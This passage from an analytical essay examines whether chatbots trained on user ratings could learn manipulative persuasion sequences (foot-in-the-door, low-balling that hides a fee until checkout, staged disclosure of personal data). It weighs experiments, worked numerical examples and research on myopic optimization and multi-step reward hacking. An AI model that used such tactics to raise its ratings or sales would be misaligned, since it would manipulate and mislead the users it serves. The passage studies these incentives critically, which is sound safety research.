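A much larger experiment, Guéguen and Jacob's (2001) *Fund-Raising on the Web*, invited 1,008 people from e-mail lists to visit a humanitarian organisation's site. Some visitors saw a page asking them to sign a petition before the donation request, while others went straight to the donation request. The petition raised compliance with the donation request. Here too the same requester asked twice with no real delay, and both requests served the same cause. A web page doesn't respond to what people write, so the result suggests that the tactic can work without a person or even a conversation. The experiment didn't test how people react when software seems to be steering a conversation towards a request.

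In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021) studied what a cleaning robot should do when someone is in its way. They tested 15 strategies, including explaining the robot's goal, humour, commands and threats, across two online experiments, one set in a train station with 61 participants and one set in a home with 93. They used foot-in-the-door only in the home, where they thought a longer relationship might make it effective. Overall, the positive and neutral strategies were more effective and acceptable than the negative ones, some of which, such as threats and commands, provoked fear and resistance.

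The experiments tested too many strategies on too few people to give a precise estimate for foot-in-the-door. Babel and colleagues also describe an experiment in which two small humanoid robots tried ten strategies from social psychology on 200 people playing a guessing game. None was more persuasive than the others, though people liked the threat least. Perhaps the choice of tactic matters less when a robot is asking, or a guessing game gives people too little reason to resist.

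### Questions that become more personal

Staged disclosure suits chatbots because they ask questions all the time. In *Disclosure decisions*, Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues (2026) gave 1,276 people in the UK an online questionnaire from a fictional data company. Its 18 questions ranged from shopping habits to sexual preferences and serious medical conditions, and people could decline any of them. People answered 93.9% of the questions when the mildest came first, 91.4% when the order was random, and 89.8% when the most invasive came first.

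The best and worst orders differ by about three quarters of one question out of 18, and it isn't clear which questions account for the difference. The tactic works only if mild questions make people more likely to answer invasive ones. But Themistocleous and colleagues suggest that an invasive opening can also make people guarded, so that they decline the mild questions too. The totals can't separate these explanations. A better test would compare answers to one identically worded invasive question with and without the mild questions before it.

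An earlier experiment they discuss found the reverse, that people disclosed more when the most invasive questions came first. The paper reporting it called this a foot-in-the-door effect, but it looks more like door-in-the-face, since the later questions seem mild by comparison. If both results are correct, the best order depends on details that nobody has identified, and a model would have to learn the order separately for each setting.

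Computers can also get people to disclose more by revealing something first. In an experiment by Youngme Moon, a computer told participants that it could run at up to 266 MHz but was rarely used to its full potential. It then asked, "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?" People disclosed more after remarks like this than when the computer only asked questions. In a later experiment, a chatbot that first gave users something useful was more likely to get their e-mail address. In *Better Data from AI Users* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023), children with prototype smart speakers in their homes revealed more of their thoughts and feelings when the speaker talked about its own experiences or about how the child might be feeling.

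However, giving people information doesn't always make them share more in return. Themistocleous and colleagues put a statement before every question in some versions of their questionnaire. When the statement explained why the company wanted the answer, people answered 93.3% of the questions. When it was an irrelevant fact, such as how many countries the company operated in, they answered 90.9%, no better than the 92.0% with no statement at all. Explaining a question's purpose gives people a better reason to answer, much as they have a reason to name their preferred airport if doing so improves the offer that follows. The higher rate therefore isn't evidence that people feel drawn to return a confidence. But the irrelevant facts weren't confidences, so this doesn't refute Moon's result.

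### What the newest studies add

There is little recent research on language models using these tactics on people. In *Unlocking the Potential of Conversational AI as a Sales Agent*, Siddique and Kwon (2025) propose that AI sales agents use foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face, and suggest combining them with messages about what the customer stands to gain or lose. They leave testing to future research. No known randomised experiment has tested a current language model's use of foot-in-the-door on real users.

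*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) tests the tactic on simulated people by rerunning the 1966 soap survey with characters played by language models. Of the characters who had answered the soap questions, 8.3% agreed to the home visit, compared with 2.8% of those who heard only the large request. The original housewives also agreed more often after answering the questions, but the simulated percentages fit groups of 36, which would mean that only three characters agreed in one group and one in the other. Even if the difference is real, it is about six percentage points, compared with 31 in the original. A developer who trained or tested a chatbot on simulated users like these could easily miss a tactic that works on humans.

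So the second premise is plausible but not well established. People respond to some of these sequences when a web page or computer uses them, though there is much less evidence on low-balling and door-in-the-face.

### Agreement is not approval

Suppose the tactics do work for chatbots. A rating still measures whether the user liked a reply, not whether he did what it asked. For the third premise to hold, the average rating of the later request B must be higher when the set-up turn A comes first:

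E[rating of B | A, then B] > E[rating of B | B alone]

As with agreement, the average rating has to include everyone who received A. For example, the phone request might lead 10 more users in 100 to buy the sleep programme, and buying might make each of them 30 percentage points more likely to give a thumbs up. That would add three thumbs up on average. If five of the other 90 felt manipulated and withheld a thumbs up they would otherwise have given, the tactic would increase sales but lower ratings.

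The robot experiments suggest that a chatbot could become better at getting agreement without becoming any better liked. In the train station, Babel and colleagues found that people's acceptance of a strategy depended on how polite the robot seemed and how much they trusted it, while their compliance depended on how much power it seemed to have over them.

Agreement might lead to a better score in at least four ways. The chatbot could ask for the rating itself, doing what they agreed to could improve the user's mood, earlier approval could make later approval more likely, or the developer could measure how long the conversation lasts.

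### Asking for the rating

If a chatbot asks for a thumbs up, complying means giving it a favourable rating. The bank chatbot did something similar, with a small request for a star rating and a large request for more feedback. But the experiment measured whether people agreed to give feedback, not how favourable the feedback was.

More feedback alone can raise a chatbot's score, depending on how the developer counts unrated replies. Suppose users rate 3% of replies and 80% of those ratings are positive. If a thumbs up counts as +1, a thumbs down as −1 and no rating as 0, the average reply earns 0.03 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.018. If asking for ratings doubles the share of replies that users rate, and the mix stays the same, the average doubles to 0.036. If the developer averages only over rated replies, the score stays at 0.6 unless asking also makes the ratings more positive.

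These tactics might well raise a chatbot's ratings from users. A chatbot that asks for a thumbs up "if this helped" prompts only satisfied users to respond. It could also get the user to say that the advice was useful before asking for the thumbs up. None of this works on paid annotators, who have to judge every reply anyway.

### When the agreed action makes the user feel better

The man who leaves his phone in another room may sleep well and come back the next day in a better mood. If he then approves of what the chatbot says, he does so partly because he agreed to move the phone the night before. Some training experiments simulate this with users whose later ratings depend on an action they took.

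In an ordinary conversation, users often give their rating before the suggested action has had time to work. A quick action might work in time, as when a chatbot asks an anxious user to take one slow breath, then suggests a ten-minute breathing exercise, and gets a thumbs up because the user really is calmer. If the single breath made the user more willing to do the whole exercise, this was foot-in-the-door, but it is hard to object to.

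Buying a sleep programme is different because the user may feel hopeful as soon as he signs up and only later find out whether it works. If he rates the chatbot before then, he rewards it for making him hopeful.

Agreeing could also be pleasant in itself. The psychologist Robert Rittle proposed that small favours lead to larger ones because the person being helped usually smiles and says thank you, which the helper enjoys. In his experiment, people who had helped a child with a vending machine didn't see themselves as noticeably more altruistic, but they were less worried that helping a stranger would cause them problems. Rittle measured their beliefs, not their mood, and most of them had helped without being asked. Still, chatbots often thank and praise people, so a similar effect could make a user more comfortable with the next request. It would affect the rating only if it also made the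 user happier with the reply.

### When one approval leads to another

Someone who has already approved of the chatbot's advice might keep approving to be consistent. Someone who has just paid for a sleep programme has a further reason to approve, since a thumbs down would mean admitting a mistake. If either effect is real, a set-up turn could directly raise the rating of the pay-off turn.

In chat logs, one thumbs up almost certainly tends to follow another, but this could be because some users are more generous than others, rather than because one rating influences the next. Suppose half of all users give a thumbs up to 90% of replies and the other half to 50%, and no rating influences the next. Second replies would then get a thumbs up 76% of the time when the first reply got one, and 57% of the time when it didn't. This 19-point gap comes entirely from differences between users. Differences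 in how well the model handles each topic would widen it.

A better test would show everyone the same replies but hide the rating buttons on the first reply for a randomly chosen group of users. If pressing thumbs up makes people more likely to press it again, users who could rate the first reply should rate the second more favourably than those who couldn't, as long as most of the first ratings were positive. No known experiment has done this with a chatbot.

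The closest evidence comes from research on survey questions. Themistocleous and colleagues describe a study in which people who first listed good things about their job answered general questions about it more favourably. They also describe research in which the order of questions changed how satisfied people said they were with public services. These results show that an earlier answer can affect a later judgment. But listing good things brings them to mind, which can change people's opinions even if they have no wish to be consistent. Giving a thumbs up to advice about phones doesn't obviously bring to mind anything good about a paid programme.

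Research on cognitive dissonance gives some support to the idea that people come to approve of what they have done. Students in the 39-laboratory replication moved slightly towards the position they had argued for in an essay, and even a small shift would matter over millions of ratings. But agreeing to a chatbot's suggestion is very different from writing an essay, so the finding may not apply.

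Ratings of single replies may also reflect how the user feels about the whole conversation. A person who has enjoyed nine replies may give the tenth a thumbs up without thinking much about it. In that case, a pleasant set-up turn would raise later ratings whether or not the user complied with its request, and an equally pleasant turn with no request would raise them just as much. To show that compliance matters, an experiment would have to compare these two kinds of turn.

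Some evidence suggests that goodwill doesn't simply build up over a conversation. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people found language models less empathic as conversations went on. We wouldn't expect that decline if early approval simply carried forward, although approval could carry forward and be offset by worsening replies.

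### Counting continued conversation

Developers may also measure how long people talk to a chatbot or whether they return, and they can reward these measures in the same way as ratings. If they count turns, any request that the user answers adds to the total, whether or not the user approves of it. Staged disclosure would be especially effective because every answer gives the chatbot something more to ask about. Lee and colleagues had a similar aim for the smart speakers in children's homes, which were designed to get the children to say and reveal more.

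People may keep going even when they would prefer to stop. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* tested this with participants who practised a visual search task with a coach. When they asked to stop, the coach repeatedly urged them to continue. People complied with a robot coach for up to 11 minutes, though less than with a human. How human the robot looked made little difference, and one of the robots was a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner. This wasn't foot-in-the-door, because the coach repeated a request instead of building up to a larger one, but anyone measuring engagement would have counted those minutes as a success.

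Zhan and colleagues analysed 322 emotional-support conversations between people and older language models, including GPT-4. They labelled each reply with the moves it contained, such as giving advice, asking a question or validating the user's feelings. Models repeated a move in their next reply 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters. Users were less willing to talk to the model again after conversations with more of this repetition (a correlation of −0.29).

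That correlation is modest, and it doesn't prove that repetition put people off. A user with a hard problem might have received the same advice several times and also had a disappointing conversation. But the correlation does suggest that a chatbot that keeps repeating a successful move may do better on individual turns and worse over the whole conversation. Whether training encourages this repetition depends on whether the developer scores individual turns or whole conversations.

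### Users who notice or get tired of being asked

The models in those conversations gave advice in 64% to 89% of their replies. Advice is often a small request, so users of such a chatbot may get one in nearly every turn, unlike a person approached once in the street. They may find an eleventh suggestion more annoying than persuasive, and if they have seen the chatbot move from free advice to a paid programme, they may recognise the pattern the next time.

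People also seem to resist more when a machine has its own goals. In an experiment that Babel and colleagues describe, participants had more negative thoughts when a robot gave a command than when it made a suggestion, and the difference was larger when the robot's goals differed from theirs. When a sleep chatbot starts selling, it reveals a goal that the user may not share. Favours can also make people suspicious. Themistocleous and colleagues cite research in which offers of money for private information made people more worried about their privacy, because the money looked like bait.

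The wish to be consistent can also work against the chatbot. Users who refuse the small request, or give an early reply a thumbs down, should be more likely to refuse and disapprove later. Something similar may have happened to people who were asked the most invasive questions first and then declined even the mild ones. A set-up turn therefore risks a refusal, and it should improve ratings only where most people are willing to agree.

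Ratings may hide some of this resentment. A user who feels cornered can close the window instead of pressing thumbs down, which leaves no rating for the reply that drove him away. If satisfied users rate replies more readily than annoyed ones, the tactic will look more popular in the data than it was.

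## When a later rating rewards an earlier turn

Even if people rate the sleep programme more favourably after agreeing to the small phone request, their thumbs up applies to the reply that offered the programme. It reinforces the phone request only if the training method also credits earlier turns. Developers decide whether it does when they choose a training method, usually for reasons unrelated to persuasion.

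### Myopic and full-return objectives

Let sₜ be the conversation before the model's reply number t, aₜ the reply, and rₜ its rating. The user then responds, and the longer conversation becomes the next state, sₜ₊₁.

Myopic optimization looks for the reply with the highest expected rating of its own:

E[rₜ | sₜ, aₜ]

Full-return optimization adds the ratings of later turns:

E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ, aₜ]

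The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later ratings count. At γ = 1, they all count in full. At γ = 0.9, a rating five turns later counts for 59% of its value, and at γ = 0.5, it counts for 3%. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that setting γ to 0 makes full-return optimization myopic.

"Per-turn training" is ambiguous because both objectives can use the same ratings. It can mean that people rate every reply, or that training credits each reply with only its own rating. One developer could collect a rating for every reply and credit each reply with the sum of them all. Another could collect one rating at the end and use it to train only the last reply. Whether training teaches foot-in-the-door depends on how far back it credits a later rating. Rating more often affects the amount and quality of the data, but doesn't by itself stop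 a later thumbs up from rewarding an earlier request.

### A two-turn example

The numbers in this example are invented. At turn 1 the model either gives a plain reply or adds a small request, which a few users find unnecessary. At turn 2 it makes the same large proposal in both cases. Users give the proposal a thumbs up with probability 0.9 if they agree to it and 0.4 if they refuse.

| | Plain reply first | Small request first |
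|---|---|---|
| Chance of a thumbs up at turn 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Chance of agreeing to the large proposal | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chance of a thumbs up at turn 2 | 0.55 | 0.625 |
| Expected thumbs up in total | 1.25 | 1.275 |

The third row is the weighted average across users who agree and users who refuse. After the small request, for instance, it is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.625.

Myopic training favours the plain reply, because 0.70 is more than 0.65 and nothing else counts. Full-return training at γ = 1 favours the small request, because 1.275 is more than 1.25. The switch comes where the two totals are equal:

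0.70 + 0.55γ = 0.65 + 0.625γ, so γ = 2/3

Above two thirds, the same ratings from the same users favour the opposite reply.

More generally, the small request scores higher overall when γ × d × g is greater than c. Here c is how much the request lowers the turn 1 rating (0.05), d is how much it raises the rate of agreement to the large proposal (0.15), and g is the difference in approval between people who agree to that proposal and people who refuse it (0.5). At γ = 1, d must be more than 0.05 / 0.5, or 10 percentage points.

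Published effects are often larger than that. A rise from 30% to 40% corresponds to r = .105, and a rise from 30% to 45% corresponds to r = .155. Dillard and colleagues found an average of r = .17 for foot-in-the-door, so an average effect would be enough in this example, at least for the charitable requests on which that average is based.

The margin is smaller for a sales chatbot. If only 5% of users would otherwise buy, r = .17 means an increase of about 10 percentage points, barely enough to make the small request worthwhile. The gain in the bank chatbot experiment may be too small. If 30% of its users would have filled in the questionnaire anyway, asking for a star rating raised agreement by about nine percentage points among everyone who was asked for one. If an immediate second request from the same source lowers agreement, as Chartrand and colleagues found, no value of γ makes the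 small request worthwhile.

Psychologists have measured the rise in agreement many times, but nobody seems to have published the other two numbers for requests like these, though they matter just as much. The next table gives the smallest rise in agreement that would make the small request worthwhile at γ = 1.

| Loss of approval at turn 1 | If agreeing adds 50 points to approval | If agreeing adds 20 points |
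|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
| 5 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| 10 points | 20 points | 50 points |

If users hardly mind a request, it needs only a small effect on later ratings to be rewarded overall. Door-in-the-face probably lowers the first rating more, since it opens with a proposal that the user is supposed to refuse. In low-balling, the attractive first offer may not lower the rating at all. Both objectives would then favour that offer, so if it became more common, that would not show that later compliance was responsible.

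The advantage in the example is also easy to reverse, because the two totals differ by only 0.025. If the small request made users three percentage points less likely to approve at turn 2, perhaps because they noticed the pattern, the plain reply would again have the higher total.

### The control-incentive theorem

The example depends on particular numbers, but Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general result about what each objective rewards. Their proof uses the concept of an instrumental control incentive, from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). An agent has this incentive over something if controlling it would help the agent score higher.

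Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. To isolate this effect, Everitt and colleagues imagine a user who sees the usual posts but holds the opinions that different posts would have produced. If that user would click more, the system could earn more reward by changing opinions.

They draw such situations as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision, and the utility nodes are what the agent is rewarded for. A diagram allows a control incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

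Farquhar and colleagues apply this rule to MONA, their method, which trains each action only on its own reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be. A MONA agent taking an action has a control incentive over the current state and rewards, but not over later ones. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over every state and reward until the end of the episode.

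The proof follows the arrows in the diagram. In the sleep conversation, one path runs from the phone request to the user's willingness to agree, and then to the rating of the paid programme. Under full-return optimization, that rating counts toward the phone request's return, so it is a utility node and the incentive exists. Under myopic optimization, the phone request may still make the user more willing to buy, but the later rating doesn't affect whether training reinforces the request.

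The theorem doesn't give the size of the incentive. A diagram can show that changing the user's willingness might increase reward, but not whether the gain would exceed the loss. In the example, with a nine-point rise in agreement, full-return training would still favour the plain reply. Everitt and colleagues also analyse one decision at a time, so applying their rule to a conversation means treating the model's behaviour at later turns as fixed, even though training changes that behaviour too.

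Farquhar and colleagues note that even without the incentive, a myopically trained agent can still stumble on a harmful strategy if its early steps happen to earn high rewards themselves. They also show that a longer horizon can lower the total reward. In a decision problem they construct, an agent that considers one step earns 91 in total, while an agent that considers two steps takes the other path and ends up with −91.

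The theorem also requires that the rating of a reply not depend on what happens later. A user violates this condition by waiting until the end of the conversation and then rating the phone request according to how well everything turned out. Farquhar and colleagues found that harmful multi-step strategies returned when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes, even though the optimization was still myopic.

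### Whether foot-in-the-door is reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call it *multi-step* when the undesired strategy takes several steps, at least two of which are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient for the overall return". In one of their experiments, a model wrote correct but very easy tests and then wrote poor code that passed them. The easy tests earned little on their own, and the code would have failed better tests.

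Foot-in-the-door has this structure in the two-turn example. Suppose an ordinary second reply, with no proposal in it, gets a thumbs up with probability 0.55 however the conversation began. The small request followed by an ordinary reply then totals 1.20. Two ordinary replies total 1.25, as does the proposal without the small request. The small request followed by the proposal totals 1.275, the highest of the four.

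However, this holds only on average. Of every 100 users, 30 would have agreed to the proposal without the small request, and someone reading a single transcript can't tell whether the user was one of them. The easy tests are simpler to catch because anyone can run the code against better tests.

The harder condition to meet is that the designer doesn't want the strategy. A company that sells sleep programmes may be glad that its chatbot has learned to ask about the phone first. Under this definition that isn't reward hacking, even if the customers would object. The definition fits better when a developer wants honest help and uses approval as a rough measure of it.

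### How far credit travels in current methods

Training methods differ in what they credit to the small request, whatever their names suggest.

| What training credits a reply with | Can later approval reach the small request? | Favoured at turn 1 in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Its own rating, after a conversation someone else wrote | No | Plain reply |
| Its own rating, in a conversation the model generated | No | Plain reply |
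| Its own rating and later ones | Yes | Small request, if γ is above 2/3 |
| The total or average for the whole conversation | Yes | Small request |
| A judge's preference between whole conversations | Yes | Depends on the judge |

Training usually rewards each reply according to its own rating. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, write that language models are "typically trained with next-turn rewards". For example, *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes generating several candidate replies to each user turn and applying DPO to better and worse ones. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to act as a clinical counsellor. In their main experiments, the model wrote one reply to a conversation from a dataset, and a reward model scored that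 reply. The earlier turns were already fixed, so they received no credit from the score.

Having the model generate the whole conversation doesn't necessarily change this. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) describes a method for training a model to play the user. The method generates a group of conversations from the same starting point and scores each by the average of its turn rewards. But each turn keeps its own reward, and training compares that reward with the group average. This would discourage a slightly unpopular set-up turn, even if the next turn did very well. When there is only one reward for the whole conversation, the method applies it to every turn, so the set-up turn is also rewarded if the conversation succeeds.

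Training can also fail when each turn is credited only with its own reward. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tasks with simulated users, including a guessing game in which clarifying questions earned no reward themselves but made a correct guess more likely. With each turn credited only with its own reward, training quickly collapsed because so many useful turns scored zero. Myopic training on ratings would not necessarily collapse, since a reward model can give every reply a score, but the result gives developers of interactive systems a reason to credit earlier turns for later rewards.

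A later rating can reward an earlier turn if training uses the sum or average of the ratings in a generated conversation. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) describes training on a weighted sum of turn rewards. In a separate experiment, Baldo and colleagues had their counsellor write up to four replies to a simulated patient. They averaged the scores, compared the average with those of other conversations that began the same way, and applied the result to every reply. If conversations with a small request scored better overall, this would make the request more likely. Unlike an average, a sum of positive scores also rewards keeping the user talking when conversations vary in length.

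When a whole conversation gets a single score, late replies are credited with earlier ratings they can't have caused. Reward-to-go avoids this by crediting each reply only with its own rating and later ones. Qian and colleagues compared reward-to-go with equal credit for all turns on several tasks, including changing a simulated user's attitude to a claim. On that task, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.58 with reward-to-go and 0.46 with equal credit, while an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.52 and 0.53. The test had only 42 cases, so the results are weak evidence about which method is better for persuasion.

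Other methods train on one reply at a time but score it by what follows. Wu and colleagues had a language model play the user and continue the conversation after each candidate reply. Compared with scoring the reply alone, looking up to three turns ahead generally improved results on a document-editing task. In a study with 201 people, training with look-ahead raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Looking ahead let the model learn to ask about things such as the tone of an article before writing it. Those questions have the same structure as a set-up turn, so the same method can also train a model to ask less welcome questions.

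*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) has the model write two replies at the same point in a conversation and continue each to the end, then trains it on the difference between the final rewards. An experiment to identify a sequential tactic would make a similar comparison, but this training also makes the model more likely to write the reply that led to the higher reward.

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, show that ordinary single-reply training can credit a reply for rewards that come later in the conversation. They record complete conversations and calculate the discounted total of the rewards that followed each reply. They train a second model on these totals to predict how much future reward a reply will bring. They then use that model in place of the usual reward model and train on single replies as before. They prove that the new policy does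 at least as well as the old one over whole conversations if the predictions are accurate and the new policy's replies have a predicted total at least as high as the old policy's in every situation.

In the two-turn example with γ = 0.9, the predicted total is 1.2125 for the small request and 1.195 for the plain reply. A developer could therefore reinforce the small request because of what it leads to, using standard single-reply software and without simulating a user. Jiang and colleagues propose collecting the conversations through A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on real users, with purchases as one possible measure of success.

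They tested the method on six kinds of simulated negotiation, with language models on both sides. A myopic version with γ = 0 often did surprisingly well, even though reward came only at the end, so it could credit only the last reply. In haggling over second-hand goods, the untrained model scored 0.36, the myopic version 0.54 and the full method 0.55. In a negotiation over five issues at once, the corresponding scores were 0.48, 0.55 and 0.65. Perhaps early moves matter more when there are several issues to trade. With the full method, the model learned without being told to ask about the other side's priorities and, in some of the games, to reveal its own less often.

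*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) introduced conversation-level preferences. Its method compares two complete conversations and uses the result to estimate the long-term value of each reply. With a simulated teacher, judged by written criteria for effective learning, the method did better than those that treated every turn separately. With a simulated car dealer, training only on preferences between conversations worked as well as training on the sale price itself.

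*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes a version of DPO that raises the probability of every step in the preferred sequence, although not in a conversation with a user. This automatically reinforces a set-up turn if it is part of that sequence. But the judge sees the small request and the large one together, and might prefer the other conversation because of that.

Some recent methods combine immediate and later rewards. *MICA* (2026), on emotional-support conversations, mixes the immediate reward for a reply with the total reward that follows it. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) combines a reward for the whole conversation with credit based on the user's next reaction. If the user cheerfully agrees to the phone request, that request could then earn credit immediately, before the chatbot offers anything for sale.

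### Why the credit is hard to learn

Even when training credits later ratings to an earlier turn, the model may learn very little from them, because so much else affects them. In the two-turn example, suppose a developer wants each difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. The 0.05 difference at turn 1 requires about 700 conversations with each opening. The 0.025 difference in the totals requires about 5,900, assuming that the ratings within a conversation are independent. Eight further turns, each with a 0.70 chance of a thumbs up whatever the opening, would raise the 5,900 to about 27,000, because they add noise to the total but no information about the small request.

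Training doesn't require a statistically significant effect, because it makes many small adjustments whose errors partly cancel. A popular chatbot has far more than 27,000 conversations, so noise would slow learning more than prevent it. In their experiment, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues used 400 conversations in each round of training, which would be too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the example.

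Long conversations also make it hard to tell which turn deserves the credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem, mostly about reasoning and about agents that use tools over many turns. When a whole episode gets one score, a mistake at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In the sleep conversation, the advice about caffeine would get as much credit for the sale as the phone request. The difference would emerge only over many conversations, some with the caffeine advice and some without.

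*EIBench* (2026) describes a way to reduce the problem in emotional-support training. The method records a simulated user's emotional state and credits each reply for how it changes that state. But this works only if the simulator represents the effect of an early move, and *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) points out that a clarification or suggestion may show its effect only several turns later. If the phone request changed nothing in the simulated user except a later willingness to buy, the request would earn no credit under this method.

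The cleanest solution would be to return to the same point in a conversation, try different replies, and see what follows. But real users can't forget what they have read, and even with simulated users the number of branches grows quickly, as *MICA* notes. Four alternative replies at each of six turns produce 4,096 conversations. Training a model to predict total future reward avoids the branching, but the model's errors can build up over a long conversation. Jiang and colleagues add that such predictions are reliable only for replies similar to those the policy already produces.

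Zhang proves that old transcripts can also be insufficient to determine even whether a move helped or hurt. Suppose something missing from the records decided which users got a small request, and every user ended up buying. Perhaps the users who got the request would not have bought without it. Or perhaps it made no difference to them, but would have stopped the other users from buying. The transcripts would look the same in both cases.

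This is less of a problem when the model trains on its own conversations. It picks each reply at random, with probabilities that depend only on the text it has seen, so two users with identical conversations so far may get different replies by chance. Their unrecorded moods can't explain which of them got the small request. The comparison may be noisy, but it is fair on average. Transcripts pooled from several chatbots or from human sales staff don't have this protection.

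An earlier turn also gets less credit the further it is from the later rating. If four turns separate the small request from the proposal, the later rating is multiplied by γ⁴, and the small request in the example wins only if γ is above about 0.90. Jiang and colleagues used exactly 0.9, to encourage quick agreements. At that setting, the small request would win with a gap of three turns but not four, even if the user remained just as willing.

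The most serious obstacle may be that each half of the tactic depends on the other. The small request gets extra credit only when the model follows it with the large proposal. Suppose the model does this after a fraction q of its small requests, and that its other second replies get a thumbs up with probability 0.55, as before. The expected gain at turn 2 is then 0.075 × q, which exceeds the 0.05 lost at turn 1 only if the model already follows up more than two thirds of the time. If it follows up once in 20 times, the gain is less than 0.004, so full-return training at first makes the small request rarer.

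The model could still learn the tactic in reverse order, starting with the last step. After a small request, the proposal earns 0.625 and an ordinary reply earns 0.55, so training makes the proposal more common after small requests. Once the proposal follows often enough, training starts to reward the small request too. This works only if the model is still making small requests by then, either because training hasn't yet removed them or because users like them for some other reason.

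## Other ways short-sighted training can produce sequences

Myopic training stops later approval from making the small request more common, but the request can still become more common for other reasons. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour doesn't prohibit it, and that it "may still occur incidentally". A sequence could emerge in at least five ways even if the update rule treats each reply separately, and several of these can operate together.

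Short horizons also haven't clearly been safer in practice. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, and expect long horizons to produce more harmful behaviour as methods improve.

### Requests that users like anyway

In the two-turn example, users gave the small request a thumbs up 65% of the time, compared with 70% for a plain reply. If the small request instead got slightly more than the plain reply, say 72%, myopic training would favor it regardless of what came next. It would also favor the large proposal at turn 2, because the proposal earns 0.625 and an ordinary reply earns 0.55. The model would produce the whole sequence even though training never credited a later rating to an earlier turn.

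Good advice often contains a small request, so this could easily happen. For example, a sensible answer to a question about sleep is to leave the phone in another room. Mild opening questions probably don't hurt ratings either, which would help staged disclosure. Door-in-the-face is much less likely to arise this way, because few users will like an opening proposal that is meant to be refused.

Low-balling may be the best example. Users will probably prefer a reply that offers the sleep programme for $40 to one that also mentions the $15 registration fee. Myopic training would then favour leaving the fee out, and the chatbot would have to reveal it at the checkout. The user would agree before hearing the full price, even though training rewarded only the attractive offer.

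A weakness of this route is that it doesn't select the small request for its effect on the later proposal. Suppose the chatbot could instead suggest a glass of water, which 73% of users like but has no effect on whether they buy the programme. Myopic training would choose the water, because its score of 0.73 is higher than the phone's 0.72. Full-return training would choose the phone, with a total of 1.345 against 1.28. Myopic training would therefore tend to produce popular requests, only some of which would happen to be effective. This matters less if almost any small favour works, as the billboard experiment suggested.

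A developer could test for this route by training one copy of a model on full conversations and another on conversations that stop before the chatbot proposes anything large. If both copies make the phone request equally often, training on the later sale did not make the request more common.

### Using agreements already in the conversation

A myopically trained model still reads the whole conversation before it replies. If users who have agreed to something small rate a large proposal more highly, the model can learn to make the proposal whenever it sees such an agreement. This can happen whether the user announced on his own that he is giving up coffee or an earlier version of the chatbot asked him to.

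Training at the later turn could make sequences much more common without making set-up turns more common. Suppose 20% of conversations already contain a small request and the model follows 5% of those requests with the matching proposal. The full sequence then appears in 1% of conversations. If training raises the follow-up rate to 90%, the sequence appears in 18%. That share can't rise above 20% unless something else adds small requests.

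Williams and colleagues show that models can learn to use this kind of context. In their therapy conversations the model wrote only one reply, so there was no earlier turn to credit. Each simulated user came with background information. Even when only 2% of users would approve of harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and treat the others appropriately, including when the background didn't describe those users as gullible.

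However, recognising a susceptible user is different from exploiting a commitment. In the earlier purchase figures, 60 in 100 people agree to the phone request and half of them go on to buy, while those who refuse never do. In the two-turn example, the proposal gets a thumbs up 65% of the time after a yes and 40% of the time after a no. If an ordinary reply gets 55% from everyone, the model will learn to make the proposal only after a yes, even though the phone request doesn't change how many people buy.

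The transcripts would look exactly like foot-in-the-door, but the small request would only have identified the people who were likely to buy. Proposing only to those who said yes raises average approval at turn 2 from 0.55 to 0.61. The total becomes 0.65 + 0.61 = 1.26, compared with 1.25 for the plain reply, so full-return training could favour the small request even if the request didn't change anyone's willingness to buy.

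The randomised test described earlier would show whether the small request persuades anyone, but not what the model has learned. To test that, a researcher could edit saved conversations so that the user made the same promise to his doctor instead of to the chatbot. If the trained model pushes the programme just as often in the edited conversations, it has learned to use commitments it didn't create.

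This route also depends on who gives the rating. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. The exception is when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022.

### Raters who look ahead

A rater may reward a set-up turn because it seems likely to lead to a good result. Farquhar and colleagues rely on such foresight in MONA and cite earlier research which found that human feedback often contains it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in his report *Scheming AIs*. If raters can recognise good next steps, short-term rewards alone can train a model to produce a long sequence of steps.

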